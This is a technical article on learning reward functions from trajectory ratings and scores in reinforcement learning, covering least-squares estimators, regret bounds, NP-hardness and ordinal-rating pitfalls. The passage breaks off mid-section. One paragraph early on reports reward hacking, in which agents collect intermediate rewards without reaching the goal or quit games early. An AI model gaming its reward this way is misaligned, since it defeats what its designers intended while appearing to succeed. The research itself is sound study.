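# Learning a policy from trajectory ratings in a Markov decision process without rewards

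## The problem: an MDP whose reward function is replaced by ratings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. An engineer usually writes the reward function, a formula that returns a number for everything the agent does. In rating-based reinforcement learning, a teacher, who may be a person or another program, instead watches recordings of behaviour and gives each one a grade such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". A learning algorithm fits a reward function to the grades, and the agent then trains on it as it would on a hand-written one.

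The approach is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became well known for its use in training language models. The research on ratings described below mostly concerns control tasks, such as getting a simulated robot to walk.

### The standard problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has six parts, $(S, A, T, \rho, \gamma, r)$. $S$ is the set of states the agent can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions it can take. The transition function $T$ gives the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given $s$ and $a$, this probability doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. The starting distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward function $r$ assigns a number $r(s,a)$ to each action in each state,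 and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Following the policy once produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, and a fixed-length piece of a trajectory is a segment. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return,

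$$G_r(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The standard objective is a policy with the highest expected return,

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi), \qquad J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[G_r(\tau)\right],$$

where the expectation averages over the luck of the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own random choices. A discount factor below 1 keeps the return well defined even for endless trajectories, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). A task that always ends can do without discounting.

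A robot crosses a garden in four steps. Each step lands on path (P), grass (G) or flowerbed (F), with rewards of 1, 0 and −2, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The route PGGF has a return of 1 + 0 + 0 − 2 = −1. The route PPPP has a return of 4, the highest possible, so an optimal policy keeps the robot on the path.

### Why rewards written by hand go wrong

An engineer could write this reward function in one line, but could also get it wrong. Suppose the engineer forgets about the flowers and gives 1 for every step on the path and 0 for everything else. GGGG and FFFF then have the same return, so training does nothing to keep the robot out of the flowerbed when the path is out of reach.

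In real tasks, the engineer often wants a yes-or-no outcome, such as a lander coming down on its pad. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise states that goal exactly, but an untrained agent may hardly ever collect the 1, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards for events that usually accompany success. Kaufmann and colleagues report that agents have responded by collecting the intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or by quitting a game early to escape negative rewards. Researchers call this reward hacking.

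*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. It also reports an experiment in which 30 experts wrote a reward function for a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose optimal policy departed significantly from what they intended, and 68% overfitted theirs to the algorithm or settings they were using. One mistake is to reward "hungry but not thirsty" at least as much as either of the fed states, because the best policy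 is then to stand at the water and drink.

According to Booth and colleagues, part of the trouble is that experts judge how good each state or action is by itself, while the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole run. This is an argument for asking people about whole trajectories, since a teacher who grades a complete run is at least judging the kind of thing that the algorithm maximises.

More tuning does not reliably help. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them watched pairs of video clips, learned which clip a domain expert preferred, and could see what return their current weights gave to each clip. Six of them also saw a running score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences. Agents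 trained on this group's final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of runs, against 20% for the five who had no score. The groups are so small that the size of the gap is very uncertain. However, the 20% has a standard error of 0.20, which is about what five people would produce if one reward worked almost perfectly and the other four did not work at all. These participants held advanced degrees, used reinforcement learning in their work, and had changed their weights about 50 times on average.

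Asking a language model to write the reward function has not been enough either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Gemini 3 to write reward functions for three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, dosing insulin for diabetes patients and driving on a highway. Giving it an extremely detailed description of the intended reward often produced a function no better aligned with that reward than giving it no description. Reward functions that the researchers fitted to preferences between imagined trajectories were much better aligned.

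### Leaving the reward blank

If nobody can write $r$ reliably, one option is to leave it out of the model and look for evidence about it elsewhere. The notation MDP\R, for an MDP without its reward function, goes back to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). It stands for the tuple $(S, A, T, \gamma, D)$, where $D$ is the distribution of starting states. Abbeel and Ng's main example was highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

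They replaced the reward with demonstrations by an expert. They assumed that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, so the value of any policy is $w^*$ times its expected discounted feature totals. If a policy's totals lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its value is at most $\epsilon$ below the expert's for any weights whose absolute values sum to no more than 1. The guarantee therefore holds even if the algorithm never finds the right weights.

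With ratings, the agent can't rely on matching good behaviour, because the rated trajectories may all be poor. It can learn about the goal only through a reward function fitted to the ratings.

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put ratings where the demonstrations had been. Their "MDP\R augmented with ratings" is the tuple $(S, A, T, \rho, \gamma, n)$, in which $n$ is the number of rating classes, and they keep the rated segments in a separate dataset, $X$. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, move the data into the tuple:

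$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, T, \rho, \gamma, n, \mathcal{D}), \qquad \mathcal{D} = \{(\tau_i, c_i)\}_{i=1}^{K}, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1, \ldots, n-1\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ holds $K$ trajectories with their rating classes, from 0 for the worst to $n-1$ for the best. (Abbeel and Ng's $D$ corresponds to $\rho$ here, not to $\mathcal{D}$.) Whether the dataset is inside the tuple or beside it is a choice of notation, since in both papers the dataset can grow while the agent trains. Other work studies the same setting, including *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025), which adds regression on the rating values.

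People used ratings in reward learning before this notation existed. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) lets a demonstrator rate each demonstration on a scale as one way to rank them, and its algorithm learns from the ranking. White and colleagues instead fit the reward directly to the rating classes. The teacher watches one trajectory at a time and assigns it a class without comparing it with any other. Two classes are enough ("bad" and "good"), and five might run from "very bad" to "very good".

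In the garden, the numbers 1, 0 and −2 now become a hidden reward, $r^*$, which lies behind the teacher's judgements and appears nowhere in the data. The teacher calls a trajectory good (2) if its return is 3 or more, neutral (1) if it is at least 0 but below 3, and bad (0) if it is negative. The teacher rates four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Steps | Hidden rewards | Hidden return | Rating class |
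|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PPPP | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 (good) |
| B | PPGG | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 (neutral) |
| C | PGGF | 1, 0, 0, −2 | −1 | 0 (bad) |
| D | GGFF | 0, 0, −2, −2 | −4 | 0 (bad) |

The learning algorithm has access to the steps and the rating classes, but not to the two columns between them or the teacher's cut-off points at 0 and 3.

That a hidden reward exists at all is an assumption. Kharyal and colleagues state it in a strict form for their theory: the teacher has a fixed reward function $r^*$, and sorts trajectories into classes without error, so that each class covers a range of returns. Writing $G^*$ for the return under $r^*$ and $c(\tau)$ for the class of $\tau$, it follows that

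$$c(\tau) < c(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; G^*(\tau) < G^*(\tau').$$

The garden teacher satisfies this exactly. A human teacher who gets tired or changes standards halfway through does not.

### Two optimisations and a target nobody observes

Learning from $\mathcal{D}$ takes two steps. An algorithm first fits a reward model $\hat r_\theta$, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, by minimising a loss $L$ that measures how badly the model's predicted returns match the ratings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the fitted model:

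$$\hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; \mathcal{D}), \qquad \hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \hat r_{\hat\theta}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The split has practical advantages. Fitting $\theta$ is ordinary supervised learning, researchers can examine the reward model before any agent trains on it, and any standard algorithm can then train the policy. A drawback, noted in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that the ratings influence the policy only through the reward model, although one might also want to steer the policy directly away from low-rated behaviour.

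What the teacher cares about is a different quantity from either of the two that the algorithms optimise. It is the expected return under the hidden reward,

$$J^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r^*(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

and the shortfall $\max_\pi J^*(\pi) - J^*(\hat\pi)$ is the regret of the learned policy. If training ends with a robot that always walks route B, the regret is 4 − 2 = 2. But computing that number takes $r^*$, which appears in neither optimisation and which nobody has written down.

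So a reward model can fit the ratings well and still produce a bad policy, and nothing in the training process will show it. For example, a model with the engineer's values, 1 for path and 0 for everything else, predicts returns of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D. That puts the good trajectory above the neutral one and the neutral one above both bad ones, as the ratings require, but the model has no penalty for flowerbeds. Kaufmann and colleagues point to a mismatch that makes this kind of error matter more. The model is fitted to match a teacher's ratings of recorded trajectories, but it is used to train an agent, which may go to places that the recordings never showed.

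### What changes for the agent and for the researcher

Ratings arrive later than engineered rewards. On route C, an engineered reward delivers 1, 0, 0 and −2, each number as the robot takes the step. The teacher gives a single 0 after the last step, possibly hours later. The delay itself does little harm, because the agent trains on the reward model instead of waiting for the teacher. The reward model supplies a number at every step, including steps on trajectories that no one has rated, so a few hundred ratings can support a training run with many more steps.

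The rating of 0 applies to the whole route and doesn't identify the step into the flowerbed as the mistake. Working out which steps are responsible for a low rating is the credit assignment problem, which comes with trajectory-level feedback. Shorter segments make the problem easier but give the teacher less context to judge by.

An engineered reward may describe the engineer's wishes badly, but it cannot be wrong within the MDP, because it defines the task. A reward model is an estimate, so too few ratings, careless ratings or a poor choice of model can make it wrong. In the offline setting, the algorithm fits the reward model once, to a fixed dataset, before the agent trains on it. In the online setting, the model keeps changing as the teacher rates new trajectories from the agent, so a step onto the grass may earn 0.1 early in training and −0.3 later. An algorithm that gradually stops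 adjusting its policy would then settle on an out-of-date goal. Kaufmann and colleagues mention learning rates that do not shrink to zero as one way to deal with this.

Success also becomes harder to measure. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent trains to maximise average return, and researchers report that same quantity. When the reward is learned, a high predicted return may mean only that the agent has found an error in the reward model. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by using a benchmark that already has a reward function. Kharyal and colleagues, for example, divide the range of environment returns into bins, use the bin numbers as simulated ratings, and then score the trained policy with the environment reward, which was hidden from the learner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which infers rewards from recorded behaviour, also evaluates its policies against a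 hidden ground truth. Experimenters can also score the reward model without training a policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rank 500 trajectories by learned return and by true return, then compute the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders agree and −1 when one reverses the other.

These checks all need a known $r^*$, which limits what they can establish about human teachers. Eight people rated trajectories for Kharyal and colleagues, and they frequently gave different ratings to trajectories with similar environment returns. They were evidently not judging by quite the same reward as the benchmark's, so a policy's score on the benchmark is only a proxy for how well it serves them. In real use there may be no score at all. For the corresponding problem with demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng suggested that the designer examine the resulting policies and pick an acceptable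 one.

### Other kinds of feedback

Ratings are one of several ways a teacher can convey what they want. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as a map from one trajectory to a value on a scale, here from 1 to 10, and defines the alternatives similarly.

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task, for example by steering the robot along PPPP. Metz and colleagues assume that demonstrations are optimal under the teacher's own reward, which rules out tasks that the teacher can judge but not do. A correction improves on an imperfect trajectory, for example by changing PGGF to PGGG. A description assigns a value to a group of states or actions ("stepping on flowerbeds is bad"). In the garden, that sentence would repair the faulty reward model above, but the teacher must know which features matter and be able to name them.

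With step-by-step feedback, the trainer reacts to individual actions while the agent is running. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which the trainer's signals served as the reward: +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval, and 0 for silence. The agent learned useful policies when the trainer was consistent and worse ones otherwise. The method avoids most of the credit-assignment problem, but the trainer has to keep pace with the agent, or the agent has to wait.

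The closest alternative to a rating is a pairwise preference, a statement that one of two trajectories is better. The four ratings in the garden already imply five of the six possible preferences, leaving open only C against D, since both are bad. Asking the teacher to compare those two would settle their order but would not reveal that both are bad. White and colleagues' main complaint about preferences is that each one carries a single bit of purely relative information. Kaufmann and colleagues see an advantage in preferences being relative, because the teacher can judge each trajectory against the other, whereas a teacher who rates trajectories one at a time has to remember what "neutral" meant fifty trajectories ago.

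## Recovering step rewards from numerical scores

If the teacher gives each trajectory a number that approximates its return, rather than a class, linear regression can recover a reward for every step. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) proposed this method in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* and called it "distance minimisation". They worked on spoken dialogue systems, where an expert can judge a whole conversation more easily than the value of a single request for confirmation.

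### The least-squares estimator

The general form below follows El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Describe each state by $d$ numerical features, $\phi(s)$, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\hat r_\theta(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. The weights stay the same along the trajectory, so they can be taken outside the sum:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \, \theta^\top \phi(s_t) = \theta^\top \mu(\tau), \qquad \mu(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t).$$

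Here $\mu(\tau)$ is a list of $d$ discounted feature totals, which anyone can compute from the recording. Each score $v_i$ therefore supplies one linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights, $v_i \approx \theta^\top \mu(\tau_i)$. With $K$ scored trajectories, the estimator chooses the weights that minimise the average squared gap,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(v_i - \theta^\top \mu(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

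Setting the gradient to zero gives $\sum_i \mu(\tau_i)\big(v_i - \mu(\tau_i)^\top\theta\big) = 0$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \Big(\sum_i \mu(\tau_i)\mu(\tau_i)^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_i \mu(\tau_i)\, v_i.$$

The inverse exists only if $d$ of the trajectories have linearly independent feature totals. For instance, if every route in the garden had as many grass steps as flowerbed steps, the scores could determine the sum of those two weights but not either one alone. The 2012 paper by El Asri and colleagues handles such cases by adding a penalty on large weights (Tikhonov regularisation), which selects one of the many solutions.

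In the garden, let the three features mark whether a step lands on path, grass or flowerbed. Their totals are then just step counts, and the exact returns of routes A to D give four equations:

$$\begin{aligned} 4\theta_P &= 4 \\ 2\theta_P + 2\theta_G &= 2 \\ \theta_P + 2\theta_G + \theta_F &= -1 \\ 2\theta_G + 2\theta_F &= -4 \end{aligned}$$

The first three equations give $\theta_P = 1$, $\theta_G = 0$ and $\theta_F = -2$, which also satisfy the fourth, so the regression recovers the hidden reward exactly. It can infer rewards for individual steps because the routes overlap. Route C has one more flowerbed step and one fewer path step than route B, and its return is 3 lower, so the reward for a flowerbed step must be 3 lower than for a path step.

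A linear model can represent a wide range of rewards because its features can be anything computable from the state. With one indicator feature per state, it can represent any reward on a finite set of states, though it then has one unknown per state. The assumption that the teacher's judgement adds up over steps is more restrictive. If a teacher minds whether the robot enters the flowerbed but doesn't care how often, no fixed step reward can match the teacher's scores unless the state records whether the robot has already entered.

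### Why not pay the score at the end?

El Asri and colleagues reject skipping the regression and giving the agent the teacher's score as a reward in the final state. The score applies to the whole trajectory, and very different trajectories can end in the same state. Routes C and D both end in the flowerbed, with returns of −1 and −4, so no single reward for ending there can equal both.

A reward given this way is non-Markovian, in the terminology of *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021), because it depends on history that the current state doesn't contain. Adding the full history to the state would fix this, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. The reward would also exist only for trajectories the teacher has scored.

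*Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013) compares policies trained on three kinds of reward in a simulated restaurant-information service. The training data were 600 dialogues, scored by a formula that penalised missing information, wrong information and length. On 200 new dialogues, the policy trained with the whole score given at the end averaged 0.007, and the one trained on least-squares step rewards averaged 0.062. A third policy, trained with a method that estimates how promising each state is and rewards the agent for moving to a more promising one, averaged 0.13. The 95% intervals were about ±0.1 and all overlap, so this is weak evidence for step rewards. With 2,300 training dialogues, the order was the same (0.04, 0.08 and 0.13).

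### How scoring errors become policy errors

Real scores are noisy, so El Asri and colleagues assume that each score equals the return under some true weights $\theta^*$ plus an error that averages zero. The fitted weights then predict scores a little worse than $\theta^*$ would, with an excess expected squared error of $\xi$. Two bounds connect $\xi$ to the quality of the policy.

To get from scores to rewards, let $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ be the error in the weights. The excess score error works out to exactly $\Delta^\top \mathbb{E}[\mu\mu^\top] \Delta$, which is at least $\lambda_{\min}\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\mu\mu^\top]$. The squared reward error, averaged over states drawn from some distribution $\nu$, is at most $\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\phi\phi^\top]$.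 Combining the two gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[(r^*(s) - \hat r(s))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\, \xi.$$

The eigenvalue ratio is large when some combination of features hardly shows up in the scored totals. Suppose grass and flowerbed steps nearly always come in equal numbers. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount then changes almost none of the predicted scores, so the fit can get both weights badly wrong while barely increasing $\xi$. These errors would not cancel for an agent that walks only on flowerbeds, so its predicted score would include the full error in the flowerbed weight.

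From rewards to policies, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu'}\Big[\big(V^{*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{2\,(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\, \xi.$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ under the hidden reward, and $V^{\hat\pi}(s)$ is the learned policy's expected return from there, so the left side is the squared regret averaged over starting states drawn from $\nu'$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ appears because an error in the reward can add to the regret at every step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it equals 100, or 10 after taking square roots.

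The coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ is the smallest number such that the policy's discounted share of time in any state is at most $C_\pi$ times that state's probability under $\nu$. If a policy spends a fifth of its time in a state that makes up 1% of $\nu$, its coefficient is at least 20. If $\nu$ gives that state zero probability, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless. Both policies matter because an error along the optimal policy's route can make it look worse than it is, and an error elsewhere can make a bad route look attractive.

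El Asri and colleagues concede that these coefficients can hardly be estimated in practice. Their first bound holds for any $\nu$, however, and choosing an equal mixture of the states that the two policies visit caps both coefficients at 2. The bound then depends mainly on $\lambda_{\min}$, so the scored trajectories must have covered every combination of features, though they need not have visited every state. A flowerbed that no recording shows still gets the right penalty if it has the same features as flowerbeds that some recordings do show. This advantage disappears with one indicator per state, because data about one state then doesn't help estimate the reward of another.

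For ordinary least squares with well-behaved noise, $\xi$ is roughly proportional to $d/K$, so doubling the number of features about doubles the number of scores needed for the same accuracy.

### Random MDPs and an appointment system

The same paper tests the estimator on 50 randomly generated MDPs. Each has 100 states, five actions per state, ten possible next states per action, and a reward between 0 and 1 for every state. A random policy produced trajectories averaging about 100 steps. To mimic an expert using a scale from 0 to 10, a simulated teacher computed each return, added noise with a standard deviation of 1 and rounded to a whole number. The loss of the resulting policies fell towards zero as the number of trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000. With 500 trajectories, the policies performed well at low noise and worse as the standard deviation rose to 5, half the length of the scale.

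This teacher discounts later steps exactly as the algorithm does. The discount factor is 0.9, so the steps after the 22nd together carry less than a tenth of the weight, and most of a 100-step recording hardly affects the score. A person who watched the whole recording would probably weigh the steps differently.

El Asri and colleagues compared their score-based method with two algorithms that receive the same trajectories without scores and treat them as expert demonstrations: Abbeel and Ng's projection method and SCIRL, a later method based on classification. They varied the share of states in which the demonstrator acted optimally. With 300 trajectories, this share had to be about 60% for the projection method to match the score-based one, and about 40% for SCIRL. With 500 trajectories, the figures were about 80% and 55%. Scoring takes the teacher time, so these results suggest using it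 mainly when the recorded behaviour is mediocre, since scores may be unnecessary if the recordings come from a near-expert.

For its practical test, the paper uses a system that negotiates appointments by voice. Real users had rated 1,734 conversations with such a system from 1 to 10. The researchers fitted a model that predicts these ratings from features such as the number of turns and the number of speech recognition failures, and used it to score simulated conversations.

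| Policy | Predicted user score | Turns | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 scored dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,500 scored dialogues | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.79 |

The learned policies finish faster but produce less suitable appointments, and the model of user ratings scores them slightly higher overall. The gain is statistically clear but small, at under 0.2 on a ten-point scale. The same model supplied the training scores and was used to evaluate the results, so the experiment shows that the method can optimise the predicted rating. Testing whether callers would be happier would require new conversations with real users.

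### A worst-case bound

The analysis above relies on errors that average out over many independent trajectories. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, drop that assumption. Let $\delta$ be the teacher's largest error on any trajectory, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between a given score and the fitted one. They prove that

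$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2(\delta + \varepsilon),$$

provided that the expected feature totals of both the optimal policy and the learned policy lie in the convex hull of the scored trajectories' totals, meaning that each is a weighted average of them.

The proof uses the fact that the fitted return is within $\delta + \varepsilon$ of the true return on every scored trajectory. Both returns are linear in the feature totals, so the same bound holds for any weighted average of the trajectories, and hence for both policies. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest fitted return, so its true return can be lower than that of $\pi^*$ only if the fitted return is too low for $\pi^*$ or too high for $\hat\pi$. Each of those errors is at most $\delta + \varepsilon$.

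The convex-hull condition is demanding because it requires at least one scored trajectory to have done as well as the optimal policy does on average. Return is linear in the feature totals, so nothing inside the hull can be worth more than the best scored trajectory. A lucky run may meet this requirement in a stochastic task, but in a deterministic task with a fixed start, the teacher must already have scored an optimal run. Outside the hull, the guarantee weakens gradually. If a policy's totals are a non-negative combination of scored totals with coefficients that add up to $\alpha$, its predicted value can be off by up to $\alpha(\delta+\varepsilon)$.

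More data doesn't shrink this bound, since a single badly mis-scored trajectory sets $\delta$. The bound is still useful after the regression has run, because $\varepsilon$ is then known exactly and one can check where the learned policy lies relative to the hull. If the teacher's only error is rounding to evenly spaced marks, $\delta$ is half the distance between marks.

### Navigating satellite terrain

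Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on a satellite photograph divided into a grid of 45 by 30 squares. They labelled the squares by hand with hidden rewards: 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees, with averages for mixed squares. A simulated teacher scored the trajectories of an agent that moved at random. The regression used five features per square, which estimate from pixel colours how likely each terrain type is. To evaluate the learned policy, the researchers shifted all rewards so that the lowest was zero, then divided the policy's value by that of the optimal policy. Because of this shift, even moving at random gives a ratio above zero.

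With 30 trajectories and scores rounded into five evenly spaced bins, the learned policy reached more than 0.8 of the optimal value on average. In another test, random errors changed each score by up to 100% of its value, and the policy still reached almost 0.8 with nine trajectories. Nine noisy equations constrain the weights fairly well because only five weights are unknown.

### More unknowns than scores

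In practice nobody may know which features matter. Burchfiel and colleagues repeated the terrain experiment with about 63,000 features from standard image-processing filters and at most 30 trajectories. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the scores perfectly. They used LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big(v_i - \theta^\top\mu(\tau_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|,$$

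and so tends to set most weights to zero. The constant $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. With 30 scores free of noise, the policy reached more than 0.88 of the optimal value. It still did well when errors were at most 12.5% of each score, but performance dropped noticeably as the noise grew beyond that.

LASSO also handled a change of terrain. The researchers fitted a reward to trajectories from the left half of the photograph, produced by three imperfect demonstrators that moved under different rules (one got permanently stuck whenever it entered trees). They then used that reward to train an agent on the right half, where it performed well even though its movement rules differed from those of all three demonstrators. The learned preference for roads over trees still applied there, whereas a policy copied from the demonstrators would have been of little use.

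A neural network can replace the linear model in the same squared loss. Ren and colleagues point out that the problem is then ill-posed, because there are far fewer trajectory scores than steps, and some rewards that fit the scores perfectly give the agent little guidance. They therefore predict each score from a random subset of the trajectory's steps, scaled up to the full length. This takes less computation for long trajectories and is equivalent to penalizing variation in the reward within a trajectory. They found this penalty crucial to performance on simulated robots.

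The penalty also introduces an error. In the extreme case of one-step subsets, and with trajectories of equal length, each kind of step receives the average score per step of the trajectories that contain it. For the exact returns in the garden, this gives about 0.68 for path, −0.25 for grass and −0.75 for flowerbed. The order is right, but flowerbeds on the same routes lower the value for grass.

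### Choosing which trajectories to score

When the teacher can give only a few scores, the learner would ideally show trajectories whose feature totals fill gaps left by those already scored. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with chosen expected feature totals is strongly NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves every case, even when all the numbers involved are small.

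The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into an MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", contains at least one true part. The MDP picks a clause at random. The policy chooses one of its three parts, which adds −1 to the corresponding variable's feature, or +1 if the part contains "not". The policy then moves to a state for that variable, where it adds either +1 or −1 to the same feature. The target total for every feature is zero. A policy that always makes the same choice in the same state can reach this target only if it never relies on $x$ in one clause and "not $x$" in another, so such a policy gives a solution to the puzzle.

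The argument works only if the policy is deterministic, a condition the theorem as stated omits. A randomised policy can mix +1 and −1 so that the total is zero even when the puzzle has no solution. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives*, had already shown that if each feature counts as a separate reward, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether any policy achieves a given list of discounted totals, but that the problem becomes NP-complete when the policy must be deterministic and memoryless. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, prove that the deterministic case is NP-complete with as few as two undiscounted totals.

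The hardness result therefore doesn't rule out designing informative trajectories, at least when the transition probabilities are known. However, a randomised policy meets its target only on average, and the run the teacher sees may be far from that target.

### Class numbers are not scores

Rating classes have numbers too, so it is tempting to put them into the same regression. In the garden, the targets 4, 2, −1 and −4 then become 2, 1, 0 and 0. No weights fit all four any more, and the least-squares solution is

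$$\hat\theta_P = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \hat\theta_G = -\tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad \hat\theta_F = 0.$$

| Trajectory | Steps | Hidden return | Class number | Fitted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PPPP | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | PPGG | 2 | 1 | 5/6 |
| C | PGGF | −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| D | GGFF | −4 | 0 | −1/6 |

The fitted returns put the four trajectories in the right order, including C above D, although their ratings were tied. But the fit gives a step in the flowerbed a higher reward than a step on the grass. Where the path is out of reach, an agent trained on this reward prefers FFFF, with a fitted return of 0, to GGGG, with −1/3, although their hidden returns are −8 and 0 respectively.

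The cause is the bottom class. Going from B to C replaces one path step with one flowerbed step, and so does going from C to D. Each replacement lowers the total hidden reward by 3, but the rating drops by one class the first time and not at all the second, because C is already in the lowest class, "bad". The regression estimates the drop as the average, 1/2, which is slightly less than the 7/12 it estimates for replacing a path step with grass. The error is systematic, so collecting more ratings of the same routes would not average it out.

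Numbering the classes 1, 0 and −1 would lower every weight by 1/4 and still rank flowerbeds above grass. Numbering them 3, 2 and 0 would make the weights 3/4, 1/12 and −1/4, which ranks grass above flowerbeds again. Both numberings put good above neutral and neutral above bad, and the teacher's words give no reason to prefer either, so whether the robot tramples the flowers depends on an arbitrary choice of spacing between the numbers.

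The five-bin result on the satellite terrain doesn't contradict this, because those bins were evenly spaced and each step up the scale meant about the same difference in return. The garden teacher's "bad" covers returns from −8 to −1, while "good" covers only 3 and 4.

Treating ratings as quantities is also a known problem in the analysis of questionnaires. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles mentioning Likert scales in three psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordinal data did this. They show that it can reverse the order of two group averages, and that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem. They recommend models such as ordered probit, which treat the answers as ordered categories.

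Some work on reward learning regresses on class numbers anyway, with adjustments. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* first takes the logarithm of the class numbers, which widens the gaps between low classes relative to those between high ones. In the garden, this happens to rank grass above flowerbeds again, but a teacher who makes the finest distinctions at the bottom of the scale would need the opposite correction. The same paper combines the regression with a classification loss and learns the weight of each. Across six simulated control tasks with two to six classes, regression alone did well only in isolated cases. Kharyal and colleagues avoid choosing a spacing between classes by using them only to rank trajectories.

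## Fitting a reward to rating classes

Regression on class numbers requires a distance between "bad" and "neutral", which the teacher never gave. White and colleagues avoid the problem by treating reward learning as classification. Their reward model predicts a return for each trajectory, a formula converts the return into a probability for each class, and training adjusts the model until the teacher's actual ratings are probable.

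### From predicted returns to class probabilities

The algorithm computes the predicted return $\hat G(\tau)$ of every rated trajectory, which is its return under the reward model. It then rescales these returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde G(\tau) = \frac{\hat G(\tau) - \min_{\tau'} \hat G(\tau')}{\max_{\tau'} \hat G(\tau') - \min_{\tau'} \hat G(\tau')}.$$

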